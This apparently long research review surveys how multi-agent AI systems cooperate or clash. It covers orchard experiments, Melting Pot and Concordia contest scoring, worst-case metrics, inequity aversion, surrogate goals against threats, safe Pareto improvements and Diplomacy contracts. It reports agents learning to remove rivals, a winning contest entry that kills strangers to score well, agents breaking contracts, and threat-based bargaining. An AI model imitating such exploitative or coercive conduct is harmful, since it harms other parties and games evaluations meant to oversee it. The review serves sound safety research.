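In an invented example, two agents, A and B, play for 100 steps. In one episode neither fires, and each collects 10 apples before the orchard runs out. In another, A hits B twice, so B misses 50 steps. The trees recover in the meantime, and A ends with 24 apples and B with 8.

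| | Nobody fires | A hits B twice |
|---|---|---|
| **Efficiency** | 20 / 100 = 0.20 | 32 / 100 = 0.32 |
| **Equality** | 1 − 0 / 80 = 1 | 1 − 32 / 128 = 0.75 |
| **Peace** | 200 / 100 = 2 | 150 / 100 = 1.5 |

The sum in the equality formula includes the 16-apple gap twice, once for each agent, which gives 32. The group in the second episode is more productive but less equal and less peaceful. A researcher who looked only at efficiency would call the second episode an improvement.

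In the experiment, an agent alone in a small orchard learned to harvest sustainably, but twelve agents together went through three phases. Perolat and colleagues called the first phase, which lasted roughly 900 episodes, *naivety*. The agents wandered, picked the apples they found and learned not to use the beam. Apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was close to its peak.

In the next phase, *tragedy*, the agents had become so good at picking apples that they stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the worst point they collected less than half as many as they had when moving at random.

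From about episode 1,500, in the phase called *maturity*, the agents learned to remove rivals when apples were scarce, and over time they did so even when apples were less scarce. Peace fell steadily, but efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually rose slightly above their levels before the collapse. Some agents were always out of the game, so fewer were picking at any moment and the trees had time to recover. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents couldn't fight, and they frequently ran out of apples before the episode ended.

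Perolat and colleagues also estimated what agents would earn with different mixtures of shooters and non-shooters. Late in training, each agent earned more by shooting, no matter what the others did, so in equilibrium everyone shoots. But the group's average reward was highest when seven agents didn't shoot. Some shooting protected the trees by removing agents, but the agents' incentives led them to shoot more than was best for the group.

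The equality measure revealed a different problem. When only one of the twelve agents had a beam, it drove the others out of part of the orchard and harvested that part sustainably, while the others stripped the rest. In orchards with walls, where a single agent could guard an entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the apples for a long time. In one of these orchards, with a richer corner, the others never caught up.

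The four measures together revealed behaviour that rewards alone would have hidden, but the conflict they recorded was mild. A removal lasts a fortieth of an episode, and no agent can end up with fewer than zero apples. Peace also depends only on the total time agents spend removed, so many brief removals count the same as one long one. Perolat and colleagues noted that their agents could not bargain, build consensus or appeal to an official, as people who share a resource do. A fall in peace here is therefore very different from a failed negotiation in which one side carries out a threat.

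### How Melting Pot arrived at one main score

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* illustrates its purpose with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival companies' cars or will soon be the majority. The cars have to drive well in many situations and deal with drivers unlike any they encountered in training. The roads also have to work if everyone drives the way these cars do.

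Melting Pot calls a game's physical world, including its map and rules, the *substrate*. Developers can train their agents there for as long as they like. For the test, the designers add a *background population* of agents that the trained ones have never met. The substrate and background population together form a *scenario*. The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios.

In a *resident* test, the agents under examination outnumber the strangers, which shows whether their way of cooperating survives a few newcomers. In a *visitor* test, they are the minority and may need to pick up the local conventions. A *universalisation* test fills every place with copies of a single agent to find out what would happen if everybody behaved like that. One group of agents had done well in a chemistry game by dividing up the work, but this test revealed that some of them had become specialists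 who were of little use without the others.

The main score is the *focal per-capita return*, which is the average reward of the agents under examination:

Score = (sum of Rᵢ over the m focal agents) / m

The score is the average reward of the focal agents and ignores rewards to the background population. If two focal agents earn 10 and 6 while six background agents earn 1 each, the score is 8, and it would still be 8 if the background agents earned nothing. The designers wanted a clear number for comparing algorithms. Their successors gave another reason for not adding everyone's rewards together, which is that the total is always zero in games of pure conflict.

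By this score, agents trained to maximise the group's reward did worse overall than agents trained to maximise their own. When everyone shares the same reward, an agent can't easily tell which of its actions helped, and it may learn to let others do the work. It may also never meet a defector in training. The clearest exception was the river-cleaning game Clean Up, where only the agents trained on collective reward did much better than chance.

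The designers also proposed secondary measures, including the background population's average reward and how equally its members shared it. Whether training for collective reward looks better or worse depends on whose rewards are counted. On average, the background population earned more alongside agents trained this way. In Chicken it earned far more, but its members shared the reward a little less equally, probably because not all of them found a cooperative agent to exploit.

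*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the tests to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. It also gave players distinct roles, which allowed fully asymmetric games. One scenario puts four agents that prefer red berries among twelve that plant green ones, and the four have to accept green. Agents trained for collective reward again did worse overall, but they did better in several games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and the open orchard.

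The main score stayed the same, and the new results showed that rescaling can make it misleading. Melting Pot usually rescales scores so that an agent acting at random gets 0 and an agent trained directly on the test gets 1. In the Coin Game, the random agent lost so heavily that the other agents looked good by comparison. Suppose it scored −100 and the specially trained agent scored 20. An agent that scored 0 would then get a normalised score of 100/120, or 0.83. Agapiou and colleagues watched their agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate in that game.

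### A rare disaster and a steady return

In another invented example, researchers test two agents in 100 encounters each. The risky agent earns 3 points in 99 encounters and loses 200 in the remaining one, which turns into a destructive conflict. The steady agent earns 0.9 points in every encounter.

| | Risky agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 100 encounters | **0.97** | 0.9 |
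| Average of the middle half | **3** | 0.9 |
| Average of the worst ten | −17.3 | **0.9** |
| Worst encounter | −200 | **0.9** |

The risky agent has the better average, and it looks much better when only the middle half of results is counted, because that excludes the disaster. But if −200 stands for a war between powerful AI systems, few people would choose to deploy that agent.

One could argue that the average is the right measure and that −200 is too small a penalty for a war. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) could largely agree, since it described the risks it worried about as among the largest "in expectation", which is also a kind of average. But the average is hard to estimate. If war were scored at −300, the risky agent's average would fall from 0.97 to −0.03. The two agents would also tie if the disaster happened once in about 97 encounters instead of once in 100, so researchers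 would have to measure its frequency very precisely to know which agent was better.

A test of 80 encounters could easily miss a rare failure. An agent that fails on average once in 100 encounters has a 45 per cent chance of completing all 80 without failing. For an agent that fails once in 1,000, the chance is 92 per cent. It would take roughly 3,000 encounters to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing that second agent fail even once, and far more to estimate its failure rate.

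CLR's other concern was encounters between separately trained agents, which training scores don't measure. Stastny and colleagues tested such encounters through cross-play, but they measured average welfare in games where the worst outcome is repeatedly missing a concert or losing coins.

DeepMind's researchers had a good answer about strangers, because they built Melting Pot to test agents with them. Some of these strangers are unforgiving, and a later contest included agents that play grim trigger, which Clifton had called extremely dangerous. Researchers can also use the secondary measures to detect agents that prosper by hurting others. But the same designers built all the strangers, and the secondary measures were optional. In a public contest in 2023, teams competed on the main score alone.

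### What contestants did with the score

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a contest whose organisers included both Clifton and Leibo. They defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", across many environments and partners. But they ranked entries by focal per-capita return, the average reward earned by the agents being tested, reasoning that they had chosen scenarios in which agents could do well for themselves while also helping the group.

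Twenty-three teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 unseen scenarios across four games, with 80 episodes of each. Eight teams beat the best existing method. But high-scoring entries often left the background population with little reward. In a video from a game about claiming territory, two agents from one entry kill the only stranger and then divide the land between themselves.

The winning team wrote rules by hand instead of using machine learning, including a way to tell teammates from strangers. In the territory game, its agents began with a set sequence of turns and shots. They treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as a stranger, then tried to get it within range and shoot it. The agents cooperated skilfully within their group, but they did so in service of the kind of predatory behaviour the organisers had hoped to avoid.

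Trivedi and colleagues concluded that using several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent such strategies. They had defined welfare as the sum of everyone's rewards "for simplicity", though they acknowledged that other definitions, such as the welfare of the worst-off, also had appeal. The average across games also hid the fact that the top two teams did very well in a few games and badly in others.

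The organisers then checked the ranking by discarding the best and worst quarters of the runs, and the ranking held up. Discarding them makes sense if extreme results are mostly noise, and it suits a contest about typical performance. But it removes the data that matter most for CLR's purposes. In the invented example, it would raise the risky agent's score from 0.97 to 3.

The following year's contest used language models in Concordia, a framework where agents describe their intended actions in ordinary language and another model, the game master, determines what happens. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, the main goal was to build a community of researchers, and the secondary goal was to produce better agent designs. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios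 Using Concordia*.

Contestants had to design one agent that could haggle over fruit, agree on a pub with friends, organise a strike, play small games on a reality show and negotiate an alliance between villages threatened by raiders. The organisers chose scenarios in which an agent could do well only by finding gains for both sides, though they added some uncooperative partners to see whether agents would notice. They hid the final scenarios from the contestants.

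Twenty-five teams submitted agents. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is a scenario's theoretical minimum and 1 is its maximum. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required a skill such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' simple "rational" baseline.

When the leading agents then played one another, the agent that had been fourth in the earlier round won, and the earlier leader came last of six. This fits CLR's argument that success with one set of partners poorly predicts success with another. But only 24 points had separated these two agents in the earlier round, and Smith and colleagues caution that such ratings are unstable when agents have similar scores. Every agent also ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the partners differed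 less than agents from rival developers would. That model sometimes failed to produce meaningful output.

The contest ranked agents mainly by Elo rating, a system from chess that depends on who beats whom and ignores the margin. This makes scores from different scenarios easier to compare, but it also counts a disaster the same as a narrow defeat. The risky agent in the invented example outscores the steady one in 99 encounters out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of about 800 Elo points, compared with a spread of 176 across the whole Concordia field. Smith and colleagues tried several voting rules as alternatives, but those also ignore the size of losses and use only the order in which agents finish.

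### Measuring what agents do

Another approach is to record the agents' behaviour as well as their reward. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt nine of these environments to run on graphics processors and gave each its own measure of cooperation. In the orchard games, the measure is the number of apples left on the map. In a mushroom game, it is the number of blue mushrooms the agents eat, because these reward everyone except the eater.

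Measures of cooperation usually rise with the group's reward, but not always. In the open orchard, agents trained with a strongly altruistic goal left about 38 apples unpicked and earned a return of about 255, while agents that shared a common reward left about 24 and earned about 420. The altruists were leaving apples for one another that nobody then picked. A high cooperation measure can therefore reflect waste. Similarly, high efficiency in the 2017 orchard depended on a lot of shooting.

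Guo and colleagues also mixed cooperative and selfish agents. In the open orchard, a single selfish agent severely reduced the others' returns because it took the last apple in each patch and nothing grew back. When the orchard was divided into two rooms, more than one selfish agent was needed to do the same damage. A single average over many mixtures would have concealed how fragile cooperation is.

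SocialJax's most useful feature for studying rare losses may be its speed. Training runs at least 50 times faster than in Melting Pot. With 4,096 copies of the Coin Game running at once and agents acting at random, it simulates about 3.4 million steps per second. At that rate, researchers could run 300,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each in about a minute and a half, which would give them a good chance of seeing a one-in-100,000 event. Simulations with trained agents would be slower, but still fast enough that running time is no longer a good reason to ignore rare events in simple games. Researchers would still have to build the possibility of a severe loss into the game.

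### Do recent evaluations report the worst losses?

Most recent tests of language models don't measure the worst outcome. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) has 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, and leading models reached the best outcome for the group in 61 per cent of cases. These scenarios are closer to CLR's subject than apple-picking games are, but a success rate counts a mild failure the same as a ruinous one. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) compares eight language models and finds almost no relation between general ability and cooperation. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the smaller o3-mini achieved 50 per cent. The paper reports averages over five runs per model. Five runs are enough to reveal a gap that large, but would usually miss a failure that happens once in 100 runs.

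*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) comes closer, with a collective-risk dilemma. In games of this kind, players can pay into a common fund, and if they fall short of a target, a catastrophe may wipe out whatever they kept. The study varies the probability of the catastrophe and reports how much of the best possible result each model lost:

| Probability of catastrophe | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
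|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 6% | 40% | 0% |
| **All probabilities** | **26%** | **25%** | **21%** |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna have almost the same overall average, but they fail in opposite conditions. Haiku wasted half the value when there was no danger and lost little when catastrophe was certain. Luna wasted nothing when there was no danger but lost 40 per cent when the danger was greatest. Someone choosing between them for a dangerous task would want the results for each level of danger. Even those results are averages, so they don't show how badly the worst groups did.

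Neighbouring fields often measure the worst cases with *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. In the invented example this is the −17.3. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) uses CVaR to train a motion planner for driving. Under an ordinary average, a severe failure with a 1 per cent probability gets a weight of 1 per cent in training, so the planner learns little from it. If training concentrates on the worst tenth of outcomes, the weight rises to 10 per cent.

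*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) reports both CVaR and the share of catastrophic episodes, meaning those in which attackers compromise enough machines to threaten the network's purpose. The methods differ in the kind of neural network they use and in whether training includes special protection against bad outcomes:

| Method | Average return in the worst tenth of episodes | Catastrophic episodes |
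|---|---|---|
| Graph attention network | **−5,864** | 3.5% |
| Graph network | −6,108 | 1.0% |
| Plain network | −6,226 | 1.5% |
| Training weighted towards the worst cases | −6,509 | 9.0% |
| Graph attention with a safety constraint | −9,694 | **0%** |

The method with no catastrophic episodes had by far the lowest returns in its worst tenth of episodes, and the training designed to protect against bad cases did poorly on both measures. So measuring the worst cases instead of the average doesn't settle which method is safest. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a catastrophe and how much ordinary performance they would give up to avoid one. Defending a network differs from bargaining with a rival, so these results can't show how often negotiations would end in disaster.

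To test whether average scores predict severe conflict, researchers would need a bargaining game in which either side can make a threat that, if carried out, would harm both far more than any deal could benefit them. Several teams would train agents without seeing each other's work. Researchers would rank the agents by average score in ordinary scenarios, then pair them across teams for many thousands of episodes of the bargaining game, recording how often threats were carried out and how large the resulting losses were. If the agents with the best averages also had the smallest losses in the worst 1 per cent of episodes, ordinary benchmarks would be a reasonable guide to the severe conflicts that concern CLR. If agents with similar averages differed widely in those episodes, as Haiku and Luna did when catastrophe was certain, the benchmarks would be failing to detect that risk.

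## Remedies: changing what agents want or changing how they bargain

In 2018 DeepMind's researchers tried to make agents cooperate by giving them a dislike of inequality. CLR's researchers focused more on how agents bargain. Some of their proposals, such as norm-adaptive policies and a welfare function agreed in advance, would make a clash less likely. Others are meant to make a clash harmless if one happens anyway.

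### Guilt and envy in Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a model of fairness from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Many people dislike having less than others, and some also dislike having more. If N players earn r₁, r₂ and so on, the model gives player i the utility

Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α / (N − 1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β / (N − 1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

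where each sum runs over the other players. The number α sets how much a player minds being behind, and β how much it minds being ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare the two loosely to envy and guilt. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

Suppose one player has 10 apples and another has 14. The poorer player's utility is 10 − 5 × 4 = −10, and the richer player's is 14 − 0.05 × 4 = 13.8. In both of the paper's games, agents can fire a beam that takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. If the poorer player fires once at the richer one, the totals become 9 and −36, and the poorer player's utility rises from −10 to 9 − 0.05 × 45 = 6.75.

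Guilt this weak would not change an agent's choice in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. With DeepMind's payoffs, exploiting a cooperator would be worth 4 − 0.05 × 4 = 3.8, still more than the 3 for cooperating. Cooperating would be the better choice only if β exceeded 0.25. But in a longer game the penalty builds up. Players collect apples at different times, so Hughes and colleagues had agents compare running totals that gradually fade. If the totals faded by 4 per cent per step, a lead of one apple would reduce an agent's reward by 0.05 at first and by about 1.25 altogether, more than the apple is worth.

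Five agents played each game. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if a separate river is clean enough. Waste keeps appearing in the river, and an agent collects no apples while it is away cleaning. The game starts with too much waste for any apples to grow, so no agent earns anything unless some of them clean. Harvest resembles the 2017 orchard, except that agents hit by the beam lose reward instead of being removed.

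Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games. Guilt helped most in Cleanup, where two agents in each group of five guilty agents came to clean large amounts of waste regularly. Envy did not help there, since fining an agent for staying in the field doesn't teach it to clean. In Harvest, guilt in all five agents brought a small improvement, while envy brought a much larger one, even when only one agent in five had it. The envious agent fined the others for taking too many apples, and they learned to take fewer.

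Hughes and colleagues argue that both guilt and envy give agents early feedback about later harm. An agent that strips a patch of apples gains reward at once but loses reward much later, and learning algorithms have trouble connecting the two. Guilt or a fine lowers the agent's reward sooner. When the researchers delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup and the envy signal in Harvest, the benefit disappeared.

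Hughes and colleagues call the cooperation in Harvest "grossly inefficient" because the group lost huge amounts of reward to fines. A single fine cancels the reward from 50 apples, so a researcher who counted only the apples eaten would greatly overestimate how well the group was doing.

### How the dispositions fare elsewhere

The guilty agents in Cleanup avoided these losses but were easy to exploit. Guilt worked only when a large share of the group had it. One developer can arrange this in a simulation but cannot expect it among agents that other companies built. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged this, and added that someone has to choose the right mixture of dispositions for each game, particularly when the players' positions are unequal.

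They still thought that individual dispositions were more promising than training every agent to maximise the group's total reward. They argued that agents trained on a shared reward adapt too closely to their partners, and that other agents' rewards may be private in practice. The privacy argument also counts against their own method, because their agents could see everyone's running reward total at every step.

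Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, tested inequity aversion with the same α and β in other games. It failed to produce cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 0 for exploiting the other player and −3 for being exploited. The formula suggests that guilt was too weak to deter defection, since it lowers the value of exploiting a cooperator only to −0.15, which is still better than −1. Envy lowers the value of being exploited to −18, which makes cooperating riskier, and this game has no beam for fining the defector. Hughes and colleagues had chosen these values for different games, so the comparison is somewhat harsh on them, but it shows that the effect of inequity aversion depends closely on the game.

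In Altmann and colleagues' own method, agents report their rewards to one another and adjust them by the difference. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this swaps the payoffs of the exploiter and the exploited, so neither wants to defect. The method kept working when the researchers changed the scale of the rewards during training. But an agent that lies about its rewards can get others penalised unfairly, so the method depends on honest reports from agents that may have reason to lie.

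### Surrogate goals

Caspar Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann developed the idea of *surrogate goals* at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). An agent adopts an extra goal that its owner doesn't care about, hoping that anyone who wants to threaten the agent will threaten that goal instead. CLR's example is a harmless button that the agent tries to stop others from pressing.

Suppose the threatener in Clifton's model, who demands something worth 5, would lose as much by pressing the button as by carrying out the original threat.

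| | Target's owner | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| **Target gives in** | −5 | 5 |
| **Target refuses and the threatener carries out the original threat** | −10 | −2 |
| **Target refuses and the threatener presses the button** | 0 | −2 |

The agent has to treat a pressed button as a loss of 10, so that the threatener is as likely as before to get what it wants. The owner may still lose 5 to extortion but will not lose 10. A surrogate goal changes what an agent wants, as guilt and envy do, but it is meant to have no effect until someone makes a threat.

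Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* lists what a surrogate goal needs in order to work. The goal must not distract the agent from its work, so it should concern something that almost never comes up. Baumann suggests preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. The threatener must also believe that the agent cares about the goal. An agent that already has the goal would rather keep it secret, because announcing it invites threats, so Baumann thinks it is easier to announce the goal before adopting it, or to build it into an AI system from the start.

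Threats against the new goal should also be about as attractive as threats against the old one. If they are less attractive, the threatener may go back to the original threat or punish the agent for adopting the new goal. If they are more attractive, the agent will face more extortion. This balance can shift, for example if better mining makes platinum cheap. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that each side may be unsure how attractive the different threats are to the other.

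The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would have reason to change itself again. Once it really cared about platinum spheres, it could protect them by adopting another surrogate goal, or it could delete the first one. Baumann replied that the agent could commit to keeping its new values, but admitted that it wasn't clear how.

### Safe Pareto improvements

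Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, turned the idea into a general theory. In their example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or refrain, and whether to raise an army. An unarmed country loses 5 to an armed one, so by default both commissions raise armies and play this game:

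| With armies | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The parliaments could instead give their commissions public, binding instructions. Neither commission may raise an army, and both must treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same numbers as before, but the countries' real payoffs are different:

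| Without armies | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | **1, 1** | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the commissions would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. Nothing changes in any other case. The new arrangement is a *safe Pareto improvement* because neither country can do worse under it, however the commissions would have played. In the equilibrium where both commissions choose at random, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they fight in one case out of 16. The instructions would raise each country's average from 0.75 to 1, but the parliaments could accept them without calculating this or agreeing on how likely war was.

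Each instruction applies only if the other parliament has issued a matching one. Otherwise the commission raises an army and demands the desert. Without that condition, a country could promise to disarm and then invade.

The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is easier to doubt, since people often coordinate using names and other details that a payoff table leaves out. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest treating any relevant context as part of the game, but they don't model that context.

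The commissions must also actually treat a harmless clash as a war. If they considered the real payoffs in the second table, both would always demand, because demanding then gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does. Each country would get 1. That is better than war, but a country that would have got 2 by default would be worse off, so the improvement would no longer be safe.

Sometimes only one side has to change its instructions. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, two robots choose between two projects and share a resource that the first is always tempted to steal, so the second guards it closely, which slows them both down. If the first robot's owner commits it to not stealing and gives it suitable goals for choosing a project, the second can stop guarding. The robots may still disagree about which project to do, but both owners do better in every case.

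### Which improvement to choose

A game may have several safe Pareto improvements, some better for one player and some for the other. The players then have to agree on one, and they may bargain as badly over that choice as over the original game.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, offer a partial answer for players who act through computer programs that can read one another's code. The programs can renegotiate if their first choices lead to a bad outcome. Under mild assumptions about what the players believe, each player prefers a program that renegotiates and accepts any deal that gives the player at least the lowest payoff they could get in an efficient outcome. In the asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, that would guarantee the row player at least 2 and the column player at least 1, whereas independently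 built agents could end up with nothing. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé also prove that renegotiation guarantees nothing beyond this minimum, so the players may still argue over the rest.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, looked for improvements in more games by letting players make payments. The players first commit to what they will do for each combination of symbolic moves, such as "dare" or "swerve", and then write down their moves. One scheme adds an outside bettor. In their version of Chicken, the two players' payoffs total 6 unless they crash, in which case they total −18. The players agree never to actually crash. If both write "dare", they instead take an outcome worth 6 in total and pay the bettor 24, which leaves them as badly off as a crash would have.

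In return, the bettor pays them in advance. If each player writes "dare" one time in six, the bettor expects to receive 24/36, or about 0.67, and might pay up to that much. The players keep this money whatever happens, and since a clash is as bad for them as before, they have no new reason to dare. If the bettor pays the full price, their expected total rises from 5.33 to 6. The scheme is like insurance in reverse, because the players pay out when things go badly.

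Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Combining symbolic moves with payments produced safe improvements substantially more often than earlier methods did, and with larger gains. But payments also tended to make it harder to choose an improvement, because they let players shift gains from one side to the other. The random games are useful for comparing methods, but they can't show how often real negotiations would allow a safe improvement.

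Another extension concerns people who set the rules for others. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes someone who can decide whether Alice and Bob play Chicken or a trivial game in which each receives $5. The theory can sometimes show that one game will turn out better than another without predicting how people will play either one. This brings safe Pareto improvements close to what Dafoe and colleagues called the planner's perspective.

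### Revealing secrets on conditions

A safe Pareto improvement makes a clash less harmful, but private information may be what causes the clash. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example in which one country offers another a share of some territory without knowing how strong the other's army is. If the first country thinks the army is probably weak, it makes a low offer. If the army is actually strong, the second country rejects the offer and fights.

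The strong country could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also learn which of its two sites is weak. Suppose the first country would gain 2 from a sneak attack on the weak site and lose 3 from an attack on the other. If it has to guess, it can expect to lose 0.5, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it would know which site to attack and would gain 2. The strong country therefore refuses the inspection, and the two countries go to war even though they could have avoided it by sharing what they knew.

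In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each player commits to reveal its private information only to players whose own commitments rule out misusing it. If one player submits a different commitment, the others withhold their information from it and punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that players who can make such commitments can sustain in equilibrium any achievable result that gives each player at least what it could secure while the others were punishing it. They also show how to write programs that implement these commitments without waiting for one another forever.

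The theorem shows that both an even deal and one that strongly favours one country are possible, but it doesn't determine which the parties will reach, so they still have a bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and Clifton present it as an upper limit on what very transparent agents could achieve, and say that current systems lack the necessary abilities.

### What the parties need to check

All of these remedies depend on agents knowing something about one another, though some need much more than others.

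| Remedy | What the parties must be able to see or verify |
|---|---|
| **Inequity aversion** (Hughes and colleagues) | Everyone's recent rewards |
| **Surrogate goals** (Baumann) | That the target cares about the new goal as much as the old one |
| **Safe Pareto improvements** (Oesterheld and Conitzer) | Each other's instructions, and that the representatives will follow them |
| **Conditional disclosure** (DiGiovanni and Clifton) | Each other's commitments, and that any secrets revealed are true |

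*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that it may be impractical for agents to reveal their commitment strategies or source code, and that different developers may implement commitments in incompatible ways. A company has commercial reasons to keep its model private. Even if it published the model's weights, nobody could yet interpret them well enough to be sure how the model would respond to a threat.

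One reply is to use promises that others can check later. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments whose breach would show in how the game is played. Aliceland can see whether Bobbesia has raised an army without reading anyone's code. It would find it harder to tell whether Bobbesia's commission treats a harmless clash as a war, so promises of this kind cover only part of that agreement.

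The parties must also want to use these devices. In its 2021 overview, the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledged that misaligned agents might not want to, while agents that strongly wanted efficient agreements might work out good bargaining methods without help. It therefore planned to study how AI systems could keep a motive to avoid catastrophic conflict even if their other goals went wrong, which brought changing what agents want into its own programme.

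### Contracts and sanctions in Diplomacy

DeepMind's researchers, meanwhile, turned to agreements between agents. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), Kramár and colleagues built agents for a game in which seven players command European powers and nobody enforces their promises. Agents that could agree on contracts about future moves outperformed agents that could not.

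Agents that kept their promises were vulnerable to others that made contracts and then broke them. Kramár and colleagues found that the advantage of breaking contracts shrank dramatically when agents were inclined to sanction anyone who did so. The remedy therefore changed both how agents bargained, through contracts, and what they wanted, through an inclination to punish that gave others a reason to keep their contracts. It also required less transparency than reading another agent's code, since a player can compare a rival's moves with the contract after the turn.

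### Punishment and the wish to harm

Punishment also supported cooperation in Harvest, but the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) listed it in 2021 among the ways that agents might come to value harming others for its own sake. The list, which drew on research into human evolution, also included signalling a willingness to accept heavy losses in a dispute, weakening rivals to gain a relative advantage, and helping one's own group by harming outsiders. CLR suggested that some AI training might create similar pressures, especially when many agents learn by competing.

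Neither CLR's overview nor the paper by Hughes and colleagues connects these two uses of punishment, so the comparison is an inference, but the utility function supports it. With two players and α = 5, a player that is well behind would give up one point to destroy more than 1.2 of its rival's points. Hughes and colleagues also tested envious agents in a game where a player could press a button to remove apples from a richer player's room. The agents pressed it, although it earned them no apples.

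The envy in Harvest is very different from a wish to cause suffering. The designers set its strength, and it disappears once the other player is no longer ahead, while an agent that enjoyed harming others would have no such stopping point. But an envious agent has the same reason to punish a lucky rival as one that stripped the orchard, whereas the sanctions in Diplomacy respond to a broken contract. If developers want agents that punish, tying punishment to a known rule seems safer than tying it to inequality. Sanctions could still follow a false alarm, as Clifton warned, or agents could come to value punishment for its own sake.

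### Evidence from language models, and what is missing

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal. In one of their examples, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob wants his agent to respond the same way if she instead threatens to burn $100. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive surrogate threat, and measured whether the model gave in to both equally often.

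They tried four methods. The simplest was a prompt explaining surrogate goals. The second was fine-tuning, which trained the model further on examples of its usual answers to ordinary threats. The third used three separate prompts: one to check whether the situation contained a surrogate threat, one to translate that threat into an ordinary one, and one to get a response to the translation. Because the steps were separate, the model decided whether to give in without seeing that the original threat was harmless. The fourth added fine-tuning for the translation step.

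Fine-tuning and the three-step method worked about equally well, and both did much better than the simple prompt. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, because a model that found no surrogate threat answered as it normally would. Prompting and fine-tuning sometimes had strong unwanted effects on other behaviour. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, so newer models may need less help.

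These results show that developers can teach a model the right response to a surrogate threat. But the scenarios specified the threats in advance, so they couldn't show whether a real threatener would choose the harmless one. With the payoffs used for the button, a threatener whose target gives in half the time expects to gain 1.5. If the target gave in to only 40 per cent of surrogate threats, the expected gain from threatening the button would fall to 0.8, and the threatener would do better to threaten the owner. If it gave in to 60 per cent, the expected gain would rise to 2.2, making threats more tempting. The target therefore has to give in to both kinds of threat at nearly the same rate. If both rates are near 50 per cent, measuring the difference between them to within two percentage points takes about 4,800 trials of each kind of threat.

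A convincing test would tell another developer's agents about the surrogate goal, then let them decide whether to make a threat and which goal to target. Researchers would record how many threats the agents made, how often they switched to the surrogate, and how much real harm they did. For a safe Pareto improvement, researchers would compare matched negotiations with and without the agreement to check that clashes were equally frequent but less damaging. If the agents became bolder once they knew a clash was harmless, the central assumption would be false.

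To test a disposition such as guilt, researchers would instead need to place the agents among unfamiliar agents built by other companies, including some that try to exploit them, and count each side's returns after fines and sanctions. They would then let the owners retrain their agents and test them again. An owner whose guilt-prone agent keeps earning less than its rivals has a good reason to remove the guilt, so a disposition that works at first may not last.

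## Which catastrophes to fear, and whether capable agents would avoid them

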